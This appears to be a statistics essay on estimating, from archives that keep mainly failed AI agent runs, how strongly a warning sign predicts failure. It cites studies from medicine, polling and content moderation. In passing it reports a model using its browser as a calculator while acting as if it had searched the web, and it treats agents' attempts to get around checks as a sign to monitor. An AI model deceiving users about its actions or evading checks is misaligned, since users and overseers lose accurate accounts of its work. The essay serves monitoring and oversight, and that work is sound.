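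Wrong probabilities do no harm if the predictions are perfect, because every error is then zero. If the probabilities are right, the corrections remove any bias in the predictions on average. *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, an introduction for ecologists, notes that the estimate is biased when both the predictions and the probabilities are wrong. It can then be further off than a simpler method, according to *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates*.

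The table gives the average error in two of the tests. The first covers 200 medical review questions, with four documents opened for each. The second uses a public research agent on 36 debatable claims and counts only its first two documents.

| Method | Medical reviews | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of opened documents | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Weights alone | 0.188 | not reported |
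| Doubly robust | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| Doubly robust, with smaller corrections | 0.158 | 0.229 |

On the medical questions, both weighted methods did worse than the plain average even though their probabilities were exactly right. Correct weights remove bias, and in a simulation they reduced it from 0.080 to about zero. But with only four documents, the weighted estimate varies so much that it is often further from the truth. Xiao and colleagues got the best results by applying only about half of each correction, which brings back some bias but reduces the noise.

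For the public agent, most of the improvement came from the predictions. In a longer test with up to ten documents, the weights did not improve accuracy, with an average error of 0.310 with them and 0.307 without. A cruder method, which moved the plain average three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer to other questions, had an error of 0.243. The weights did make the estimate depend less on search order. When the researchers reversed which side's documents came first, the estimate changed by 0.16 with the weights and 0.43 without them.

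Xiao and colleagues also simulated a case where the analyst estimates the probabilities from visible features of the documents. The average error was 0.0570, compared with 0.0576 for exact probabilities. This is weak evidence that estimated probabilities are good enough. Both versions applied only 5% of the correction, so even poor probabilities would have made little difference.

When some documents have no chance of selection, the method gives a range instead of a single number. The same calculation works for a warning sign. If 10% of good runs could never have been kept, and the sign appears in 20% of the rest, then q is between 18% (if none of the missing runs had the sign) and 28% (if all of them did). The range can be too wide to use. In one simulation, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, so the range covered about 96% of the scale.

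A developer that kept a short summary of every run but full records of only some could use the doubly robust method. It would use a classifier that takes little compute to predict from each summary whether the run showed the sign, then use the full records to correct for the classifier's errors.

### Patients whom doctors chose to test

Doctors confirm some heart conditions with an invasive test, which they give only to patients they are worried about. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied what happens when a model learns to predict disease from heart tracings (ECGs) of tested patients alone. Their simulation has two kinds of disease:

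- Hidden disease affects 32% of patients and has no effect on the ECG.
- Among the other patients, the risk of visible disease rises from 5% with the most normal ECG to 35% with the most abnormal.
- A symptom that doctors can see but the model can't appears in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the rest.
- Doctors test 90% of patients with the symptom. Without it, they test between 5% and 90%, depending on the ECG.

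By these figures, 75% of tested patients with the most normal ECGs are ill, compared with 56% of those with the most abnormal. This is because patients with a normal ECG are rarely tested unless they have the symptom, and the symptom usually means hidden disease. Among untested patients, the shares are 14% and 56%. A model trained on tested patients will therefore predict a higher risk of illness for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one, when the reverse is true for untested patients.

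Schubert and colleagues trained models on about 18,800 tested patients and evaluated them on about 11,200 untested ones, repeating this ten times. They measured how often a model gives a sick patient a higher risk score than a healthy one, where 50% is no better than chance.

| Training method | Sick patient ranked higher |
|---|---|
| No weights | 37.8% |
| Weights based on the ECG alone | 37.8% |
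| Weights based on the true testing probabilities | 63.8% |
| No weights, trained on visible disease only | 63.8% |

Weights based on the ECG made no difference because all patients with the same ECG get the same weight. These weights change how much each kind of ECG counts, but the model learns the share of tested patients with a given ECG who are ill, and that share stays the same. The true testing probabilities also depend on the symptom. To make tested patients represent untested ones, each tested patient gets a weight of (1 − e)/e, where e is the probability of being tested. For the most normal ECG, the weight is 0.11 for a patient with the symptom and 19 for one without it, so the patients with the symptom, who caused the reversal, hardly count.

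Real data showed a similar reversal. Three ECG models trained on tested patients ranked those patients correctly 74% to 77% of the time, but ranked untested patients correctly only 38% to 48% of the time. The outcome was a procedure to restore blood flow for tested patients and a serious heart event within 30 days for untested patients, because nobody had diagnosed the untested group. The researchers did not try weighting on these data, so only the simulation tests the correction.

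An AI developer would face the same problem if reviewers saved runs because the model's reasoning looked suspicious, but the analyst weighted runs only by length and task. Saved runs of similar length and task would then get the same weight, however strongly the reasoning had affected which ones the reviewers saved.

### When a few records carry most of the weight

The standard measure of how much precision large weights cost is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

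effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Suppose an archive has 95 records with a weight of 1 and 5 with a weight of 50. The weights add up to 345 and their squares to 12,595, so the effective sample size is 345²/12,595, or about 9. For a sign with a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for 100 equally weighted records. Changing one of the five heavy records from not showing the sign to showing it would raise the estimate by 14 points.

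*Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses hospital records from Seoul with 7,726 respiratory virus test results, of which 12.7% were positive. Doctors had also ordered blood tests for some of the patients, including CK-MB, a marker of heart damage, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting. The researchers took only the records with a given blood test, weighted them by age, sex, department and date, and checked how close the weighted positive rate came to 12.7%.

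| Records used | True rate | Unweighted | Weighted | Gap removed | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic answers (regression) | 50.7% | 58.1% | 56.4% | 23% | 472 of 515 |
| Patients with a CK-MB test | 12.7% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 65% | 1,363 of 4,608 |
| The same, with extreme weights capped | 12.7% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 13% | not reported |
| Patients with a D-dimer test | 12.7% | 8.5% | 8.9% | 9% | 1,663 of 4,787 |

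The paediatric department accounts for much of the CK-MB result. It had about 42% of all positive virus tests, but its doctors ordered CK-MB in only about 19 of its 837 records (2.3%). The weighted estimate therefore uses those 19 records to represent the rest of the department's records. Capping the largest weights undoes most of the correction.

Weights can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high, because weights that hardly vary add little noise but also can't correct much. In the arithmetic study, the effective sample size was 92% of the original, and reweighting removed less than a quarter of the gap. With the CK-MB weights, it was 30%, and reweighting removed about two-thirds.

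### What to report with a weighted estimate

*Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), a review of methods in genetics, warns that when unmeasured factors drive selection, weighting changes the numbers and may falsely suggest that the bias is gone. Readers therefore need to see the unweighted result alongside the weighted one, plus the variables in the model, the effective sample size, the largest weight and the result with extreme weights capped. They also need to know how many runs had almost no chance of being kept. For one of the blood tests in Seoul, 626 records had an estimated probability below 1% of having a result, and only three of them had one.

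The analyst should also show how much an unmeasured link between the sign and being kept could change the answer. If runs with the sign are k times as likely to be kept as similar runs without it, the odds of the sign among kept runs are k times the true odds. For a weighted estimate of 10%, the true rate would be 5.3% if k is 2 and 18.2% if k is one half. People who know how the archive was assembled can judge which values of k are plausible.

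Hartman and Huang offer a more general version for surveys. With the weights scaled to average 1, the bias from an omitted variable is

bias = ρ × √(variance of the outcome × variance of the weights × R²/(1 − R²))

where R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the omitted variable, and ρ is the correlation between the resulting error in the weights and the outcome. Their *robustness value* is the size that R² and ρ² would both need to reach to overturn the conclusion. For a 2020 election poll that put Joe Biden 4.6 points ahead in Michigan, it was 11%. For a North Carolina poll with Donald Trump 0.4 points ahead, it was 1%.

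A high value can still be misleading. In the arithmetic study, an omitted variable would need to reach about 32% on both measures to produce the error that remained after applying the regression weights. That makes the estimate look safer than the Michigan poll's, but the error did occur. The weights varied so little that a missing variable could easily account for a third of the variation in the ideal weights. Hartman and Huang therefore suggest leaving out each known variable in turn to see how much bias a comparable unknown one would cause.

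Developers can also run their own test if a counter recorded blocked commands in every run. They can estimate the frequency of blocked commands from the weighted archive and compare it with the true count. A large discrepancy would show that the weights are wrong, but a close match is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may still fail for other signs.

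## A worked estimate for an archive that keeps only failed runs

Reweighting needs at least some records of runs that ended well, and the developer introduced at the start has none. Of 1,000,000 runs, 200 failed, and only those 200 have full records. The warning sign appears in 120 of them. How much the developer can learn about the sign depends on what other data survive. The table gives the results for five cases in which the true background rate q is about 2.5%. The ranges reflect only uncertainty about q.

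| What survives besides the failures | Background rate q | Risk given the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of the other runs | 2.2%–2.8% | 0.43%–0.54% |
| A total count of the sign | 2.5% | 0.48% |
| A rough score for every run, with 2,000 records read | 2.1%–2.9% | 0.42%–0.56% |
| The tasks and the model, with 4,000 reruns | 1%–6% | 0.2%–1.2% |
| Nothing | 0%–100% | 0.012%–100% |

### A random 1% of the other runs

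A random 1% sample of the 999,800 runs that did not fail contains 9,998 records. Reviewers find the sign in 250 of them, so q is 2.5%. Each sampled record has a weight of 100, and each failure has a weight of 1.

| | Failed | Did not fail (estimated) | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 120 | 25,000 | 0.48% |
| Sign absent | 80 | 974,800 | 0.0082% |

A run with the sign is about 58 times as likely to fail as a run without it (95% interval 43 to 79). An alert based on the sign would still go off in about 208 good runs for every failure it caught, so it makes sense only if checking a run takes little effort. For the next million runs, the share of runs with the sign that fail is less certain, between about 0.38% and 0.59%, because the number of failures with the sign will also vary by chance.

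If the system kept different shares of different kinds of run, each kind needs its own weight. *A regression model for risk difference estimation in population-based case–control studies* gives a lung cancer example in which 1,617 male controls represented a population of 774,221 men, or 479 each, and 499 female controls represented 851,550 women, or 1,706 each. With 1,537 male and 406 female cases, the three-year risk was 2.0 per 1,000 for men and 0.5 per 1,000 for women.

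*Estimating risk ratio from any standard epidemiological design by doubling the cases* (Ning, Lam and Reilly, 2022) describes a way to adjust a risk ratio for other differences between runs, such as the type of task. Analysts enter each failure twice, the second time as a non-failure, and fit a weighted logistic regression. The "non-failures" then include every run, so the odds in the enlarged data equal the risks in the original data, and the regression gives a risk ratio instead of an odds ratio. The duplicates make the usual standard errors too large, but the paper provides corrected ones. With 200 failures in a million runs, the risk ratio and odds ratio are almost identical (58.2 and 58.5). On a hard benchmark where 80% of runs with a sign fail and 40% of runs without it do, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 6.

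### A total count of the sign

Suppose the system discarded all the good runs but a counter recorded that 25,120 of the million runs showed the sign. Subtracting the 120 failures that showed it leaves 25,000 good runs with the sign, and dividing by all 999,800 good runs gives a q of 2.5%. This estimate has no sampling error because the counter covered every run.

Subtracting 120 barely changes the estimate here, but it would change it a lot for a rare sign. If the counter had shown only 150 runs with the sign, 30 of them would have ended well, and the risk given the sign would be 80%. An analyst who forgot to subtract would count all 150 as runs that ended well and get 44%.

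The risk ratio needs even less information. Yada (2017), in *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data*, derives it from the failures and the share E of all runs that show the sign:

risk ratio = (failures with the sign / failures without it) × (1 − E)/E

In this example, the formula gives (120/80) × (0.97488/0.02512), or 58.2. It doesn't use the failure rate, so it also works when the developer has only a random sample of the failures and doesn't know how many there were in total.

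Public health agencies use the same formula, called the *screening method*, to estimate how well vaccines work. As *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness* explains, they compare the vaccinated share of patients with the vaccinated share of the population. If 40% of patients and 80% of the population are vaccinated, the risk ratio is (0.4/0.6) × (0.2/0.8), or 0.17, so the vaccine prevents about 83% of cases.

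Germany monitored its COVID-19 vaccines this way from July 2021 to March 2023, because data protection rules prevented it from linking records of cases, tests and vaccinations. Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann (2024), in *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness*, report that the results generally agreed with those of other studies, but they describe two problems that could also affect AI runs:

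- Hospitals tested every patient on admission. Once the milder Omicron variant had spread, many "hospitalised COVID-19 cases" were people who had come in for something else. Counting them made the vaccines look less effective, so the national health institute narrowed its definition of a case.
- After most mandatory testing ended in 2022, vaccinated people tested themselves more often than unvaccinated people, so more of their infections entered the data. The institute stopped publishing estimates for mild illness. A developer has the same problem if staff look harder for failures in runs that show the sign.

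The counter and the reviewers must also use the same definition of the sign. Suppose reviewers mark every attempt to get around a check, while the counter registers only blocked attempts and so misses 40% of the runs with the sign. The counter would show 15,072 runs, and the risk would appear to be 120 out of 15,072, or 0.80%. The developer can test for this mismatch by running the counter's rule on the 200 failure records. If the rule fires in only 72 of the 120, the risk with the same rule applied to both counts is 72 out of 15,072, which is 0.48% again.

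### A rough score for every run

Sometimes the full records of good runs still exist but are due for deletion, and nobody has time to read many of them. Suppose a small model has scored every run for how likely it is to contain the sign. The scores are too inaccurate to use alone for counting the runs that contain the sign, but the developer can use them to choose which records to read.

This is *two-phase sampling*, in which researchers take a cheap measurement of every unit and an expensive one of a subset. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cites a 1970 paper in which Tenenbein combined an unreliable classifier with an exact one and worked out how many units each should classify for a given budget.

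The developer divides the 999,800 good runs into three bands by score, then reads a random sample from each:

| Score | Runs | Records read | Records with the sign | Estimated runs with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 200 | 140 | 14,000 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 600 | 60 | 8,000 |
| Low | 899,800 | 1,200 | 4 | 3,000 |
| Total | 999,800 | 2,000 | 204 | 25,000 |

Dividing 25,000 by 999,800 gives a q of 2.5%. Without the weighting, the sign would appear in 204 of 2,000 records, or 10.2%. The standard error of the estimated number of runs is

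√(sum over the bands of N² × p(1 − p)/n)

where N is the number of runs in a band, n the number of records read and p the share of those with the sign. This gives about 1,900 runs, so q is 2.5% give or take 0.37 points. A simple random sample would need about 6,700 records to be as precise.

The estimate is valid even if the score is inaccurate, because records are sampled at random within each band. A badly calibrated score still helps if it separates records with different rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about models' reported confidence in their answers.

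Readers find almost nothing in the low band, but it holds an estimated 3,000 of the 25,000 runs. Skipping it would give a q of 2.2%, with no indication that anything was missing. The band also accounts for 62% of the squared error, because its estimate rests on only four records. One more record with the sign would add 750 runs to the estimate.

The error is smallest when the number of records read in each band is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)). For these bands that means about 220, 560 and 1,220 records, close to the numbers in the table. The developer won't know p in advance, so it helps to read in stages, as in the multiwave designs of *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The developer could read 100 records per band first, then use the results to allocate the rest.

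Pinterest does something similar every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. It draws each item with a probability based on its views times a risk score, then weights it by the inverse of that probability (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A small constant added to the score keeps every item's probability above zero. This method made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as sampling by views alone did.

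Favouring high scores too strongly widens the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violations with low scores carried very large weights. When the researchers made the score a much poorer indicator of violations, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

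Even with a score, true cases can be hard to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but its researchers struggled to collect 100 verified violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide intervals.

### Rerunning the tasks

If the good runs are gone but the list of tasks survives and the model still works, the developer can make new comparison runs. Unlike in replay, each run starts from the beginning of an ordinary task. Suppose the developer picks 4,000 of the million tasks at random and reruns each once, in an isolated environment to prevent real damage. About one rerun will fail. If 100 of the others show the sign, q is 2.5%, give or take 0.5 points.

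The tasks must come from the whole list, not just from the 200 that failed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes an agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each, succeeding every time on 77 and never on 28. Because the outcome depends heavily on the task, rerunning the failed tasks would mostly show how the agent behaves on hard ones. For the same reason, running 4,000 tasks once each is more informative than running 400 tasks ten times each.

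The greater uncertainty is whether the reruns resemble the original runs. The developer may have updated the model or its instructions. Websites and code repositories will have changed, and any user who answered the agent's questions is no longer there to do so.

OpenAI has measured how much such changes matter. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, picked random points in real ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything that followed, and had a new model write the next response. They used these responses to predict how often the model would misbehave after release, then compared the predictions with the real rates. Most were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000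 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the test environment or from chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

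A developer can run the same check on new runs by recording a few thousand ordinary runs in full, rerunning their tasks, and comparing how often the sign appears in each set. Without this check, it would be reasonable to allow for a factor-of-two error in either direction. That widens the range for q from 2%–3% to 1%–6%, and more reruns would hardly narrow it.

Agents are harder to rerun when they use tools. For OpenAI's internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tool results. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

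An old measurement of q can be nearly as useful as new reruns. For GPT-5.4, the simulated conversations predicted the real rate better than the previous model's rate did in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the categories where the rate had changed by at least half, they predicted it better in 8 of 11. If the task list is lost too, public conversations may be a substitute. Predictions from conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ones.

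### Nothing but the failures

With only the 200 failure records and the total number of runs, q can be anything from 0 to 1. If no good run showed the sign, every run with the sign failed. If every good run showed it, the risk of failure given the sign is 120 out of 999,920, or 0.012%, and all 80 runs without the sign failed. The failure records fit both extremes equally well, so we can't tell from them whether runs with the sign are more likely to fail than runs without it.

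Outside facts can narrow the range. Suppose the sign can occur only after a permission error, and a server log shows that 50,000 runs had such an error. At most 50,000 runs showed the sign, so the risk is at least 120 out of 50,000, or 0.24%, and the risk ratio is at least 28. Suppose also that support staff have logged 500 harmless runs in which users asked about the sign. The risk is then at most 120 out of 620, or 19%. The range is still wide, but it shows that the sign has some value for predicting failure and that failure doesn't almost always follow it.

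The developer can also narrow the estimate by assuming that runs with the sign fail at least as often as runs without it. Then at most 60% of runs can show the sign, and the risk for runs with the sign is at least the overall 0.02%. Jun and Lee (2020), in *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions*, use this kind of reasoning to study drug gangs in Rio de Janeiro, combining a survey of gang members with a census of the population. They assumed that being out of school never makes anyone less likely to join a gang, and that people who are out of school would be at least as likely to join as the others even if both groups had the same schooling status. Under these assumptions, being out of school multiplies the risk by between 1 and about 15.

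A case-crossover comparison uses earlier moments of the failed runs to show whether the sign tends to come just before the failure. Those moments limit q only if we also assume that good runs show the sign no more often than failed runs did at the same early stage. Under that assumption, if 16 of the 200 failed runs showed the sign in an early ten-step window, the share of good runs showing it in such a window would be below about 13%. The assumption could easily be wrong. For example, asking for help early may be more common in runs that go well.

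### Failures that nobody recorded

All of these estimates assume that the 200 recorded failures are the only ones. Suppose another 100 runs failed without anyone noticing. The developer has counted them as good runs, so the random 1% sample contains about one of them, and the estimate of q hardly changes. The effect on the other results depends on whether the missing failures resemble the recorded ones.

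| | Recorded failures only | 100 more, typical | 100 more, mostly without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with the sign | 120 | 180 | 130 |
| Failures without the sign | 80 | 120 | 170 |
| Share of failures with the sign | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| Risk given the sign | 0.48% | 0.72% | 0.52% |
| Risk ratio | 58 | 58 | 30 |

If the missing failures are typical, the developer underestimates every risk by a third but gets the risk ratio right. If they mostly lack the sign, the estimated risk for runs with the sign is nearly right, but the sign is only about half as good as estimated at separating runs that fail from runs that don't. An alert based on the sign would catch 43% of failures instead of the expected 60%. The second pattern seems more likely, since the sign may lead staff to notice a failure.

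A developer who knows that 100 failures are missing but nothing else about them can bound the risk ratio, which is 26 if none of them had the sign and 107 if all did. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends such bounds for public databases of AI incidents, which mostly capture highly visible events. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

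Missing failures are so rare that their number is harder to estimate than q. A sample of 9,998 supposedly good runs has a 37% chance of containing none of the 100. If reviewers find exactly one, the total could be anywhere from about 3 to 560. Independent sources such as refund requests or reverted code changes are more promising. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also advises developers to review apparent successes whose checks the agent skipped, because nobody has verified their success.

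Recording software can also miss failures. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes a logging tool for the coding agent Claude Code that ran on the PostToolUse event. That event occurs only after a tool call succeeds, so the first released version never recorded a failed command. If failed commands were the warning sign, an archive built with that version would show none in any run.

### Signs chosen after reading the failures

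*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests starting by reading the 20 most recent failures in full. This is useful for getting ideas, but it is a poor way to measure s, the share of failures that show a sign.

Suppose reviewers could notice any of 1,000 features in a run, each of which appears in 20% of runs regardless of how they end. The chance that a particular feature appears in at least 10 of 20 failures is 0.26%, but the chance that at least one feature does is about 93% if the features are independent. The reviewers would then report that such a feature precedes half of all failures and is two and a half times as common in failed runs as in good ones. It would appear in about four of the next 20 failures.

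A large random sample of good runs does not prevent this mistake. It gives the correct background rate for the feature, 20%, but s is still too high.

To correct this, reviewers should write down the definition of the sign and then test it on failures they didn't use to choose it. If they found the sign in 16 of the first 20 failures, they should set those aside and use the other 180. If 104 of those show the sign, s is 58%, give or take 7 points. Later runs are a better test because nobody can have seen them when writing the definition, and because reviewers can use them to check whether the sign still works after the model and its tasks have changed.

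Williams and colleagues took this approach with GPT-5.4. They fixed the grading model's instructions, registered three hypotheses, and froze their predictions before looking at the real rates. One hypothesis was that their method would beat the assumption of no change since the previous model. The overall test did not support it, and because they had registered the hypothesis, they could not quietly replace it with one that did better.

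Earthquake researchers have a similar dispute. In *Do earthquakes start with precursory slow aseismic slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet (2024) describe adding up ground movements from 3,026 GPS records over the 48 hours before 90 large earthquakes. They found that movement accelerated for about two hours before the ruptures. According to Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard repeated the analysis after removing noise shared by nearby stations, and the signal disappeared. Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this but replied that the correction may also remove a real signal. More analysis of the same 90 earthquakes may not settle the dispute. A fairer test would be to fix a method now and apply it to future earthquakes and to ordinary days at the same stations.

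### How many comparison runs to read

With n comparison runs, dividing the standard error of q by q gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − q)/(n × q)) ≈ 1/√(n × q)

The approximation holds when q is small. The product n × q is the expected number of comparison runs with the sign, so only that number matters. A relative error of 10% requires 100 such runs, and therefore

n ≈ 100/q

| Background rate q | Comparison runs for a 10% relative error | For a rough estimate (10 runs with the sign) |
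|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 40 |
| 2.5% | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.25% | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.025% | 400,000 | 40,000 |

The first row uses the exact formula for the 10% error because 25% is too large for the approximation. The 10% is one standard error, so the 95% interval is about 20% either way. The developer would need nearly four times as many runs to narrow the interval to 10% either way.

More precision than this is rarely useful, because the count of 120 failures with the sign has its own relative error of about 9% when used to predict future risk. If 100 comparison runs show the sign, the combined error is about 14%. With 400 it is about 10%, and with an unlimited number it would still be about 9%.

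A rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. If q is 0.025%, reading 40,000 runs would find about 10 with the sign, and the risk given the sign would be between 21% and 50%. Any risk in that range would justify stopping the run for a check. For signs this rare, a counter or two-phase sampling can avoid most of the reading.

The formula requires q, which the developer is trying to estimate. One solution is to read the comparison runs in random order and stop at the hundredth one with the sign. The estimate is 99/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs read. Using this instead of 100/n corrects a slight bias that comes from always stopping on a run with the sign.

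### What to record from the start

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties with a simple recording rule that has three parts.

*The system should choose the random sample before outcomes are known.* When each run starts, it can use a random number to give the run, say, a 1% chance of being recorded in full. It can also keep every failure. If the system chose at the end, runs that crashed or never finished might have no chance of selection. Based on the table above, keeping 0.4% of a million runs is enough for signs that appear in 2.5% of runs, but a sign with a background rate of 0.1% would need 10%.

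Each record should include the probability that the run was kept, since that probability can change. Suppose the system keeps 1% of the first 500,000 runs, then 0.1% of the next 500,000 to save space. A new version of the model, introduced at the same time as the change, raises the background rate of the sign from 1% to 4%. The archive holds 5,000 runs from the first period, 50 of them with the sign, and 500 from the second, 20 of them with the sign. Counting the records directly gives 70 out of 5,500, or 1.3%. Weighting each record by the inverse of its logged probability, which is 100 for the first period and 1,000 for the second, gives the correct 2.5%.

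A trace can store this probability in OpenTelemetry's threshold field. Failures that the system always keeps need a label that marks them as such, because their weight is 1. The label should also record whether the random draw would have selected the run anyway, so that an analyst can separate the random sample from the rest.

The archive should keep a one-line record of every run, giving the task type, model version, length, outcome and number of blocked commands. These records take up very little space. They provide the totals for subtraction and the bands for two-phase sampling, and an analyst can use them to check whether the weighted records reproduce known numbers. The outcome field needs a third value for runs that nobody checked, since recording them as successes would hide any failures among them.
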